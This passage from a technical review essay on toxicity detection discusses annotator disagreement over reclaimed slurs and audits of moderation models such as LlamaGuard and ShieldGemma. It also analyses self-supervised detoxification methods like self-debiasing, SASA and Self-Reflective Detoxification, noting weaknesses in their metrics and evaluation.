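*D<sub>o</sub>* is how much the annotators disagreed and *D<sub>e</sub>* is how much they would disagree by chance. If they disagree 40% of the time and chance would give 50%, alpha is 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers usually consider 0.8 high. The table's last two rows give the average gap between Perspective's identity-attack score for a text and the share of annotators who would report it, so a smaller number means a closer match.

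| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Overall agreement (alpha) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Answers in favour of reporting, author in the group | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Answers in favour of reporting, author outside it | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Perspective's average gap, author in the group | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Perspective's average gap, author outside it | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

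The imagined speaker made a large difference. Annotators wanted to report n-word texts more than twice as often when they imagined that an outsider had written them. The difference was smallest for the b-word, which people of all genders now use in both friendly and hateful ways. Annotators answered both questions about the same text, which may have exaggerated the contrast by revealing what the study was about. Even so, no single score for the text alone could match both sets of answers.

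Perspective's scores were closer to the judgements about outsiders for two of the three words, but the gaps for the f-word were nearly equal, at 0.30 and 0.31. Most of this pattern comes from the n-word, and Perspective scored every n-word text at 0.40 or higher.

The small average gap of 0.14 for the n-word also doesn't show that Perspective could tell which texts an outsider shouldn't have written. The annotators agreed slightly less than chance would predict on whether to report n-word texts by outsiders (alpha was −0.06). If six people each reported texts at random 54% of the time, a program that gave every text a score of 0.54 would have an average gap of about 0.17, which is only slightly worse than Perspective's.

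Some of the largest gaps between Perspective's scores and the share of annotators who would report a text came from texts that people easily understand. Perspective scored a remark about smoking 20 cigarettes at once 0.70 above that share, because the remark used British slang for a cigarette that is also an anti-gay slur. It also gave a high score to a quotation from the rapper Noname's song "Self".

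The annotators disagreed most about whether a use was reclaimed. Alpha on that question was 0.07 for the f-word, 0.18 for the b-word and 0.05 for the n-word. Merging pride and insular reclamation barely helped, giving 0.10, 0.21 and −0.03. When the two were kept separate, all the annotators gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of texts, and that answer was nearly always "neither". Readers apparently can't apply Jeshion's distinction reliably to a single post, though the distinction itself may be sound.

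Some of this disagreement was about facts. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. Others were about who may use a slur. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. The researchers emphasise differences in people's lives and histories, and conclude that membership of a group doesn't produce a reliable set of labels. But annotators who saw isolated texts also lacked a lot of information. Showing them the whole conversation and the author's profile would help to separate the two kinds of disagreement, since better information should reduce disagreements about what happened but not about what is acceptable.

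### What the moderation systems decided

Chance and Chang, who also worked on *IYKYK*, later used the same texts to audit eight systems, with Perspective as a baseline because platforms now need a replacement for it. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The other four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The audit compared each system's decision that a slur was reclaimed or derogatory with the majority view of the annotators, using Cohen's kappa:

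$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often the system and the majority agreed, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. About 59% of the texts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Across all three words, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and nearly always negative for the n-word, where Llama 3 had the best result at 0.04. Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better or worse than the others. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded 59% accuracy, and only when the prompt included definitions.

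WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its designers built it mainly to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. These texts aren't requests, so the result is weak evidence of how well it does that job, but it is a good reason not to use WildGuard to moderate a forum.

More surprisingly, LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. Its written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics, a definition that shouldn't cover a friendly greeting between members of the same group.

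Chance and Chang then tried a prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 for detecting reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' written reasons changed more uniformly. Without definitions, their reasons for calling a use of the b-word reclaimed included words such as "affectionately" and "playful". With definitions, "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" dominated the reasons for all three slurs. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most common terms in explanations of why a use was derogatory.

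They conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. A model that has just read a definition will naturally repeat its words, whether or not the definition affected its decision. There is also no common scale for comparing changes in vocabulary with changes in labels. Besides giving definitions, the new prompt told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had when they decided whether a use was reclaimed. The original prompt didn't mention this assumption, so some of the improvement may have come from asking the models the same question as the annotators.

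### A better score without better judgement

ShieldGemma had the largest improvement, with its F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64. It works by estimating the probability that a text breaks a written policy. Chance and Chang added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation, and counted a text as derogatory if the probability was above 0.5. Their measure of success was

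$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of reclaimed texts that the system passes, *FP* is the number of derogatory texts that it passes, and *FN* is the number of reclaimed texts that it flags. Derogatory texts that it correctly flags don't appear in the formula, so F1 can rise when a system simply becomes more lenient. The following invented example uses 59 reclaimed texts and 41 derogatory ones:

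| Invented system | Reclaimed texts passed | Derogatory texts passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 of 59 (37%) | 15 of 41 (37%) | 0.46 |
| Lenient | 41 of 59 (69%) | 28 of 41 (68%) | 0.64 |
| Passes everything | 59 of 59 | 41 of 41 | 0.74 |

None of these systems can tell the two uses apart, yet their scores cover the whole of ShieldGemma's improvement and go beyond it.

Something close to this happened with ShieldGemma. The new sentence lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed texts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed texts, so lowering its estimates for both kinds of text corrected many of those errors, at the risk of letting more real abuse through.

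The drop of 0.13 is about twice the drop of 0.06, so Chance and Chang aren't quite right to describe the shift as uniform. For the n-word, though, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. For the b-word, the estimate fell slightly more for derogatory texts than for reclaimed ones. The overall difference must therefore come from the f-word or from the mix of texts. The new sentence may have helped ShieldGemma separate the two uses of the f-word a little.

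### How much agreement was possible

Chance and Chang report that all the systems do worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. But a system can only agree with a majority view to the extent that the majority view is stable. Suppose a second panel of similar people judged the same texts. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the two panels' average answers:

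$$r = \frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

Here *k* is the number of people on each panel. With the alphas for the merged "reclaimed" label that the audit used, *r* is about 0.71 for the b-word, 0.39 for the f-word and zero for the n-word. The value is highest for the b-word partly because it had nine annotators. The systems' agreement with the majority was also highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, but unreliable labels could produce that order even if every system handled all three words equally well. For the n-word, a second panel could not have been expected to agree with the first, so a kappa near zero is almost no evidence about the systems.

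The evidence that systems flag too much is stronger because it doesn't depend on people agreeing about each text. The annotators wanted to report only 24% of n-word texts if a member of the group had written them. A system that flags nearly all such texts is too strict by that standard, whichever texts make up the 24%.

The audit also had to fit very different outputs into two labels. It labelled a text "derogatory" whenever LlamaGuard flagged it, although LlamaGuard can also flag a text for sexual content. More seriously, it treated the annotators' answer "neither", which meant neither kind of reclamation, as "derogatory". The remark about cigarettes, for example, isn't a reclaimed use of the f-word, but it isn't an insult either. If most annotators chose "neither" for it, the audit would have marked a model wrong for recognising it as harmless.

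Omni-Moderation's answers may also reflect its underlying general-purpose model more than the moderation service that a platform would use. The service returns scores for categories such as hate and harassment, but Chance and Chang list it among the systems that wrote labels and reasons in reply to a prompt.

Most of the audited models date from 2024. Kang and colleagues found that newer models are far better at recognising polite attacks, and these models may well do better with slurs too. A more capable model would be better at recognising a song lyric or British slang, but it couldn't know the author's identity unless its input revealed it.

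### Guessing who wrote it

One response is to infer the author's identity. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) built a system that does this for MultiPRIDE, a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish tweets. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, each tweet with its author's biography and asked whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. They trained one network to reproduce these guesses and combined it with another that detects reclaimed slurs.

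The combination didn't help. Its average F1 in their own tests was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simpler system also received the biography, so DeepSeek's guesses were based on information the simpler system already had. The result therefore doesn't show that the author's identity is irrelevant.

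The data also show that an author's group membership, even if a system could identify it perfectly, wouldn't be enough to tell whether a use is reclaimed. DeepSeek labelled 430 Italian tweets as written by affiliated authors, but only 207 tweets contained a reclaimed use. Even if affiliated authors wrote all 207, more than half of the 430 contained no reclaimed use. For Spanish, the same calculation gives at least 63%. Some of these other tweets may mention a term neutrally rather than with hostility, but a rule that treated every use by an affiliated author as reclaimed would often be wrong.

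People also cannot reliably infer the author's identity from the text. Veloso and colleagues had volunteers judge whether the author of a sentence belonged to the relevant group, and their agreement with the main annotator was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether the sentence was harmful was 0.66. Author biographies do not always reveal group membership either. In one reclaimed example from MultiPRIDE, the biography gives only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia.

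Guessing a speaker's sexuality also puts their privacy at risk. A person may be open about being gay with friends but not with an employer, and in some countries exposure can lead to prison. A platform that infers sexuality to protect someone's jokes creates a record that it could leak, sell or hand to the police. The inference may also be wrong, and it is likely to favour people who display their identity in ways the system recognises. Someone who is not out would get less protection, or have to disclose more to get it.

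Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They say they use their guesses about whether authors are LGBTQ+ only to train the system and don't claim to identify anyone. That limits the harm from their experiment, but a platform that adopted the method would still have a network trained to make those guesses about each author. *IYKYK* opposes predicting authors' identities, even to improve moderation, because such predictions support surveillance. One interviewee described losing a Facebook Marketplace account because their biography contained the word "trans".

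The same problem would arise inside a language model. If its offense signal for a slur fell only when the author belonged to the targeted group, its hidden states would have to contain an estimate of the author's group, and anyone with access to those states could train a probe to extract it. Sensitivity to this kind of context can't be fully separated from profiling, though a model could rely on what authors choose to say about themselves in the conversation.

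Using only what people disclose would leave many posts undecided. Chance and Chang suggest human review for those posts, and they would limit automatic decisions to categories that don't depend on who is speaking. Human reviewers would lack the same information as the annotators and have the same disagreements, but they could look at the replies or ask the author. Some members of the group won't want to see the word from anyone. Letting each person filter slurs from their own feed would serve them without deleting posts for everyone else, although a single switch for the n-word would also hide the friendly uses that many Black users want to keep.

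## Safety methods that learn from the model's own concept of toxicity

Some safety methods take their judgements of toxicity from the model they are meant to improve. The developer asks the model what is toxic, or reads the answer from its hidden states, and then uses the answer to train or steer it. If the model mistakes a drag queen's joke for toxic speech, training on that mistake can affect everything it writes afterwards, whereas a moderation system that made the same mistake would only remove the post.

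The appeal is mostly practical. Human labels are expensive, and for many languages and kinds of abuse nobody has collected enough of them.

### What people still supply

The name "self-supervised" suggests that nobody tells the model what to look for, but somebody always does. The methods differ in how much people specify:

| People supply | For example | The model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite words | "Honest" and "dishonest" | The difference between its hidden states for each |
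| A description or prompt | "The following text is harmful:" | The change this makes to its predictions or hidden states |
| A list of principles | Choose the less aggressive response | Verdicts, criticisms and rewrites |
| Labels | Two million comments with toxicity scores | The hidden states in which a classifier finds a boundary |

A method that uses two words depends almost entirely on what the model already associates with them, while in one that uses two million labels, the annotators' standards largely determine where toxicity begins. Calling the second method self-supervision is a loose use of the term, although the labels aren't for the model's own outputs.

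This input also lets a developer mention relationships. For example, instead of rude language, a description could refer to remarks that hurt the person they are aimed at. The early methods took their descriptions from Perspective.

### From a description to a constitution

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) first tested whether models could recognise toxicity. They gave each model a text, asked whether the text contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They did the same for five other attributes, such as threats and profanity. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance, but the largest matched Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time, and a T5 model with 11 billion parameters matched them 87.3%.

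They then used this ability while the model was writing. The model predicts the next word twice, once normally and once after a line announcing that the text contains toxic language. If the announcement makes a word more likely, the method reduces that word's normal probability:

$$\tilde{p}(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{\lambda \min(0,\,\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = p(w) - p_{\text{toxic}}(w)$$

Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 2% normally and 8% after the announcement. Then Δ is −0.06. With *λ* set to 50, the method multiplies the 2% by *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, which leaves about 0.1%.

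If the text has already mentioned that two people are friends, both predictions reflect this. But announcing rude language probably makes "idiot" more likely between friends as well as between strangers, so the method would suppress the word in both cases. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method often removes harmless words. They also point out that it must choose each word before the rest of the sentence exists, so it can't account for anything later that would make the word harmless.

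On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the share of continuations that Perspective rated toxic fell from 61.1% to 45.7% with *λ* at 10 and to 29.5% with *λ* at 100. Banning 403 words lowered it to 44.5%, about as much as setting *λ* to 10.

Later methods replaced the description with other signals from the model. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes training a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text that GPT-2 itself had written, then using the copy to re-rank the original's candidate words. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, worked with the attention heads. For every new token, the model processes the text once after a negative prefix, such as the one in the table, and once after a positive prefix. The method subtracts the difference from each head's normal output *v*:

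$$v_{\text{new}} = v - s\,(v_{\text{negative}} - v_{\text{positive}})$$

The strength *s* is greater for heads that the prefixes affect more, and for heads whose normal output resembles their output for the negative prefix. The method needs no training or separate classifier. As with ProFS, the subtraction may also cancel the model's representation of who the speakers are, because the text after the two prefixes is identical. The remaining difference depends on what the model associates with the word "harmful".

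Since 2023, Anthropic, which develops Claude, has used a method called constitutional AI, which relies on a list of principles. According to TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), the model answers a prompt, then criticises its answer against the principles and revises it, sometimes more than once. The developer trains the model on the revised answers. In a second phase, another model picks the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning uses that model's choices instead of human ones.

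A list of such principles from Anthropic (2023) includes choosing the response "least intended to bully anyone" and the one that is "least threatening or aggressive". The first is closer to offense than anything in Perspective's definition because it refers to intention. It would allow friendly teasing and rule out polite humiliation, if the model applying it can tell them apart.

The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer and describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to *Claude's New Constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also reports combining documents that reflect the constitution, demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. Self-critique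 has thus become part of a larger process in which people write the principles and the model does much of the interpreting.

### A model that writes its own list of warning words

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, rely more on the model itself. They first tested whether models can recognise toxic sentences, using 10,000 examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about groups of people. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B flagged every toxic statement and only 1.1% of the harmless ones. The version without instruction tuning flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones.

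The tuned model's result is impressive because most of ToxiGen's toxicity is implicit, so a list of rude words would miss much of it. But the statements are generalisations about groups, with no speaker and listener whose relationship could affect whether they are toxic.

Their method, Self-Reflective Detoxification, has five steps:

1. The model continues 8,000 ToxiGen prompts and then picks out the toxic expressions in its own text. The words it picks most often form its "signal list", which has 50 words in the main experiments.
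2. The model continues more prompts while a program compares each new word with the list. If the word isn't on the list, the model carries on.
3. If the word is on the list, the model rereads what it has written and answers yes or no to whether it contains anything toxic, harmful or offensive.
4. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text and continues from the new version.
5. The researchers use direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the rewrites over the originals.

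The top five words for Llama 3.1 8B were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible". Two other models had "not" in their top five, because the method records every word of a toxic phrase and phrases such as "not capable of being civilized" were common. Including "not" in the list triggers a check on many ordinary sentences. These extra checks take time, but they also catch some hostility that contains no rude words.

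The table shows the percentage of continuations that Perspective rated toxic, for 4,000 ToxiGen prompts held out from training. It compares training on a model's own pairs with training on the existing datasets ParaDetox, whose pairs people helped to write, and DetoxLLM, whose pairs ChatGPT generated.

| Model | Before training | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
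| Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

The models' own pairs gave the best result every time, and scores on a standard test of general knowledge didn't fall. But the comparison favours those pairs, because both they and the test came from ToxiGen prompts. On prompts from ParaDetox, the share of toxic continuations from Llama 3.2 3B fell only from 9.2% to 7.3% after training on its ToxiGen pairs. A fairer comparison used the same 6,000 prompts for CMD, an automatic method that uses Perspective to find toxic phrases. On another test, CMD lowered the 3B model's share of toxic continuations from 26.8% to 14.4%, and Self-Reflective Detoxification lowered it to 11.4%.

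Suppose the model writes "How brave of you to wear that" as one character's attempt to humiliate another. If none of these words is on the list, the model never evaluates the sentence, even if it would have classified it as cruel, and the sentence never enters the training data as something to avoid. A longer list misses fewer such sentences. From 6,000 prompts, Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,383 training pairs with a five-word list and 11,423 with a hundred-word list.

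The method handles friendly insults better. "You're so stupid" triggers a check whoever says it, but unlike a ban on the word, the check lets the model keep the text if it decides the text is harmless. The check covers only the text the model has generated, so if the prompt introduced the characters as old friends, the model has to judge the insult without that information. In the published pseudocode, the check also runs as soon as the listed word appears, before the model can write anything that shows the insult is friendly, such as "said her oldest friend" or a character laughing.

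The rewriting instructions, which require the model to keep the core message but express it in positive language, may cause a different problem. One example turns "He is weak and can't handle anything" into "He is working on building his resilience and managing challenges." This might be kind in a private reference, but it is condescending if a manager says it about a trainee in front of the whole office, and the trainee may find it worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues assessed the rewrites with automatic measures of toxicity, fluency and similarity in meaning, but a rewrite that is very similar in meaning to an insult may still be an insult.

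### Labels, matched sentences and opposite words

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, avoid retraining the model, but they need labels. Their method, SASA, starts from two million comments that people had scored for toxicity. They counted every comment with a score above zero as toxic, so one with 0.1 had the same label as one with 0.9. This gave about 600,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million harmless ones. They ran the comments through the language model, took the hidden state at the last token and calculated a direction:

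$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{toxic}}\right)$$

The two *μ* terms are the average hidden states, so this is a difference of means. Multiplying by *Σ*<sup>−1</sup> corrects for how much the hidden states vary in each direction within each group. While the model is writing, SASA calculates how far each possible next token *x* would move the text towards the harmless side, converts these distances to scores *m*(*x*) that add up to one, and adjusts the probabilities:

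$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{\beta\, m(x)}$$

In one example, the text includes "I hate you" and an accusation of seeking attention, and ends with "I wish you". SASA lowers the probability of "die" as the next word from 3% to 0.3%. The number *β* controls how strongly SASA intervenes.

For each hard prompt, Ko and colleagues generated 25 continuations and took the highest Perspective score, then averaged these scores across prompts. SASA reduced the average from 0.87 to 0.43 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.73 to 0.23 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. A leading method that uses a separate reward model reduced it to 0.48 for Llama 2. On GPT-2 Large, SASA reached 0.27, while self-debiasing reached 0.38 with similar fluency. Toxification reversal scored 0.77 with about three times SASA's perplexity, although Leong and colleagues had reported that it performed comparably to the best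 methods. Ko and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so this result isn't conclusive, but the difference is large.

When Ko and colleagues added a ban on 403 words, Llama 2's toxicity score fell further, from 0.43 to 0.18, though perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7. Much of the remaining toxicity, as Perspective measures it, therefore depended on those words. Such scores can miss threats, as one of their sample outputs shows. The prompt has someone call a woman a crude name, say they would "destroy" her and start to describe how they would treat her. The original model repeated the insult, while the model with SASA continued with "she deserves", which adds no rude word but leaves the threat intact.

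Like other probes trained on labelled comments, SASA's classifier is unlikely to learn to use information about the speakers' relationship, even if the hidden states contain it.

A second approach trains the probe without labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, build on an earlier technique called contrast-consistent search. They add "Yes" to one copy of a statement and "No" to another, then train a probe to give the two copies scores *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> that make the following loss as small as possible:

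$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the probe's loss is smallest when the scores for "Yes" and "No" add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second term keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is harmful, but people still wrote the statements in matched pairs, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." They also have to look at examples to find out which end of the probe's scale means harmful, because swapping the ends can leave the loss unchanged.

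The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of models with 2 billion or more parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller ones. Some pairs of statements differed only by the word "not". When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced it with the meaningless "ttt", the measures of consistency changed a lot. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained "not", so the probe couldn't have separated them just by detecting that word.

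This is encouraging evidence that a signal can follow meaning, but the signal is closer to agreement with a prejudice than to offense. It was also used only to evaluate models, not to train them. To adapt the method to offense, a researcher could describe a friend or a stranger saying "You're hopeless" to Dana, add "Dana felt insulted", and end with "Yes" or "No". The probe might still pick up some other regular difference between the scenes. Sadiekh and colleagues mention earlier work in which contrast-consistent search picked up an unintended difference of this kind.

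*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses just two contrasting words to find a direction for honesty in a model's hidden states. Clark uses a template to make pairs of prompts that begin with "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" and end with the same question, such as what the capital of France is. Just before the answer, the hidden states for the two prompts are about 95% the same, and the remaining difference provides the direction. Clark then trains adjustments to the model that move its hidden states either way along this direction while keeping its text coherent. After training on 800 such pairs, the adjustments changed a small Gemma model's answers to moral dilemmas that involve honesty. Clark still needs a small set of test questions to find out which way corresponds to honesty, since this varies between training runs.

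Nobody has shown that this works for offensiveness. Clark also tried "friendly", but the standard deviation across runs was larger than the average. Someone can also be friendly and rude at once, as Maya's friend is. "Rude" and "polite" would probably give a direction for wording, while "hurtful" and "harmless" might give one closer to offense. The templates also instruct the model to be a certain kind of speaker, so the direction might affect how the model talks without affecting how it interprets other people's remarks.

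### When a detector's errors become training data

A signal that mostly follows rude words can lead to errors. In an invented example, a detector processes 1,000 messages and flags 90% of those with rude wording and 10% of the rest.

| Kind of message | Number | Offensive? | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and rude | 200 | Yes | 180 |
| Banter | 300 | No | 270 |
| Politely hostile | 100 | Yes | 10 |
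| Neutral | 400 | No | 40 |

The detector flags 500 messages, of which 190 are offensive. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the detector flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{190}{500} = 38\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{190}{300} \approx 63\%$$

If the test set contained only the hostile rude messages and the neutral ones, precision would be 82% and recall 90%, so the detector would look quite good. Precision also depends on how common banter is. With 30 banter messages instead of 300, as might happen under a news article, precision would be 74% and recall would still be 63%.

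Suppose a model writes this mix of messages, and a developer trains it to avoid whatever the detector flags. The model might learn to write only the kinds of message that the detector passed, in the same proportions. Or it might learn to replace each flagged message with a polite version that keeps any hostility, so that rude attacks become polite attacks and banter becomes neutral. The developer then runs the same detector on the new messages.

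| | Detector's flag rate | Offensive messages | Banter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Model drops what the detector flags | 18% | 22% | 6% |
| Model rewrites it politely | 14% | 30% | 3% |

In the first scenario, the flag rate falls by almost two-thirds, but offense falls by only about a quarter. Polite attacks make up 82% of the remaining offensive messages, up from 33%. In the second scenario, the flag rate falls even further, although the model is as offensive as before. Both versions of the model now produce almost no jokes.

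Training also makes these errors harder to correct. Banter nearly always appears among the examples to avoid, so training does less to teach the model to distinguish a friendly "idiot" from a hostile one. Polite attacks mostly appear among the examples to imitate. If the trained model then judges the next round of training data, it may repeat both errors with more confidence and without outside correction. GloSS and SAE steering run a similar risk when researchers choose directions or features by their link to rude words. Any of these methods could suppress reclaimed slurs along with hostile ones.

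How far this happens in practice is unclear. A sentence check like the one in Self-Reflective Detoxification should preserve some of the banter, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training on a model's judgements can make some of its later judgements worse. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 tweets, some containing implicit hate. After training, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but its AUC rose only from 0.689 to 0.709. In their ToxiGen results, the AUC equals the average of the accuracy on toxic text and the accuracy on harmless text. If they calculated it the same way here, the sum of those two accuracies rose by only about 4 points. An 8-point rise in overall accuracy would then be possible only if the model got better at judging one kind of tweet and worse at judging the other.

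### Circular evaluation

In the invented example, the developer used one detector both to train the model and to grade it. Wehner and Fritz used Detoxify in much the same way. Self-Reflective Detoxification and SASA are less circular, because their training signal comes from the model's verdicts or from human labels, and the grading is done with Perspective.

A separate grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Any grader that relies mostly on rude words would have shown an improvement in both scenarios above. The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' test of their signal list. Sentences with a listed word mostly got Perspective scores above 0.5, and sentences without one mostly scored lower, so they conclude that the list separates toxic sentences from benign ones. If Perspective relies on similar words, the scores would split this way even if the list missed every polite attack.

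As a better check, Schick and colleagues asked people to judge continuations of 100 prompts. Self-debiasing cut the share that people rated toxic from 39% to 20%, and the share that Perspective rated toxic from 69% to 31%. But the raters used descriptions based on Perspective's and saw short passages with little context, so their ratings may not reflect how the same words would affect people who know each other.

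Closer agreement with Perspective isn't always an improvement. Schick and colleagues cite a small comparison in which human toxicity ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.65. The largest GPT-2 model's ratings correlated with Perspective's at 0.64, though on different texts. A model that agreed with Perspective much more than people do would probably be reproducing some of its errors.

Once Perspective shuts down, more developers will probably use language models as graders. If the grader is closely related to the model being trained, the two may share a concept of toxicity and miss the same things. A developer could check for this by asking people to rate a hundred messages of each of the four kinds, showing them the relationship and the surrounding conversation. The sample has to include messages that the detector passed, because a polite attack that it missed won't be among the flagged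 ones.

### When caution about words may be enough

The argument for using word-based filters in a customer-service bot also applies to most chatbots. They usually talk to strangers and lose little by avoiding phrases like "you absolute idiot", and users who want to be teased can ask for it.

This defence covers only one of the two errors, because polite condescension can hurt a stranger as much as a friend. A chatbot that never swears can still be condescending, for example by explaining a user's own job to them. The defence is also weaker when the model works with other people's words, as when it moderates a forum, summarises a family's messages or writes dialogue for a novel. Schick and colleagues suggest letting users adapt the description to the task, so that a crime writer could keep violence but still filter out other things. A similar setting could allow insults between characters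 who are friends.

Developers could also make the contrast depend on the relationship between the speaker and the target. For toxification reversal, the negative prefix might be "In the following text, a man insults a stranger to humiliate him", and the positive one "In the following text, a man insults an old friend, and both enjoy it". Both prefixes mention insults, so the difference between them should reflect the relationship more than the rude wording, as it did in the two-number example. Nobody seems to have tried this with offense. Schick and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging because full descriptions worked better than single keywords such as "rude", which suggests that even GPT-2 could use some of the detail.

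More capable models should be better at judging toxicity. Larger models recognised toxicity better in Schick and colleagues' tests, as did instruction-tuned models in Zhang and colleagues'. Newer models were also far better at labelling politeness in Kang and colleagues' test on a court drama. These improvements help methods that ask the model whether text is toxic more than methods like SASA, which depend on old labels however capable the model is.

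Even a model that judges toxicity very well can't correct a sentence it isn't given, or account for a friendship that the developer leaves out of the input. In Self-Reflective Detoxification, the model could judge every sentence instead of only those with a listed word, and the check could include the prompt. The main drawback would be the extra time, since Llama 3.1 8B already took 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts with the word list.
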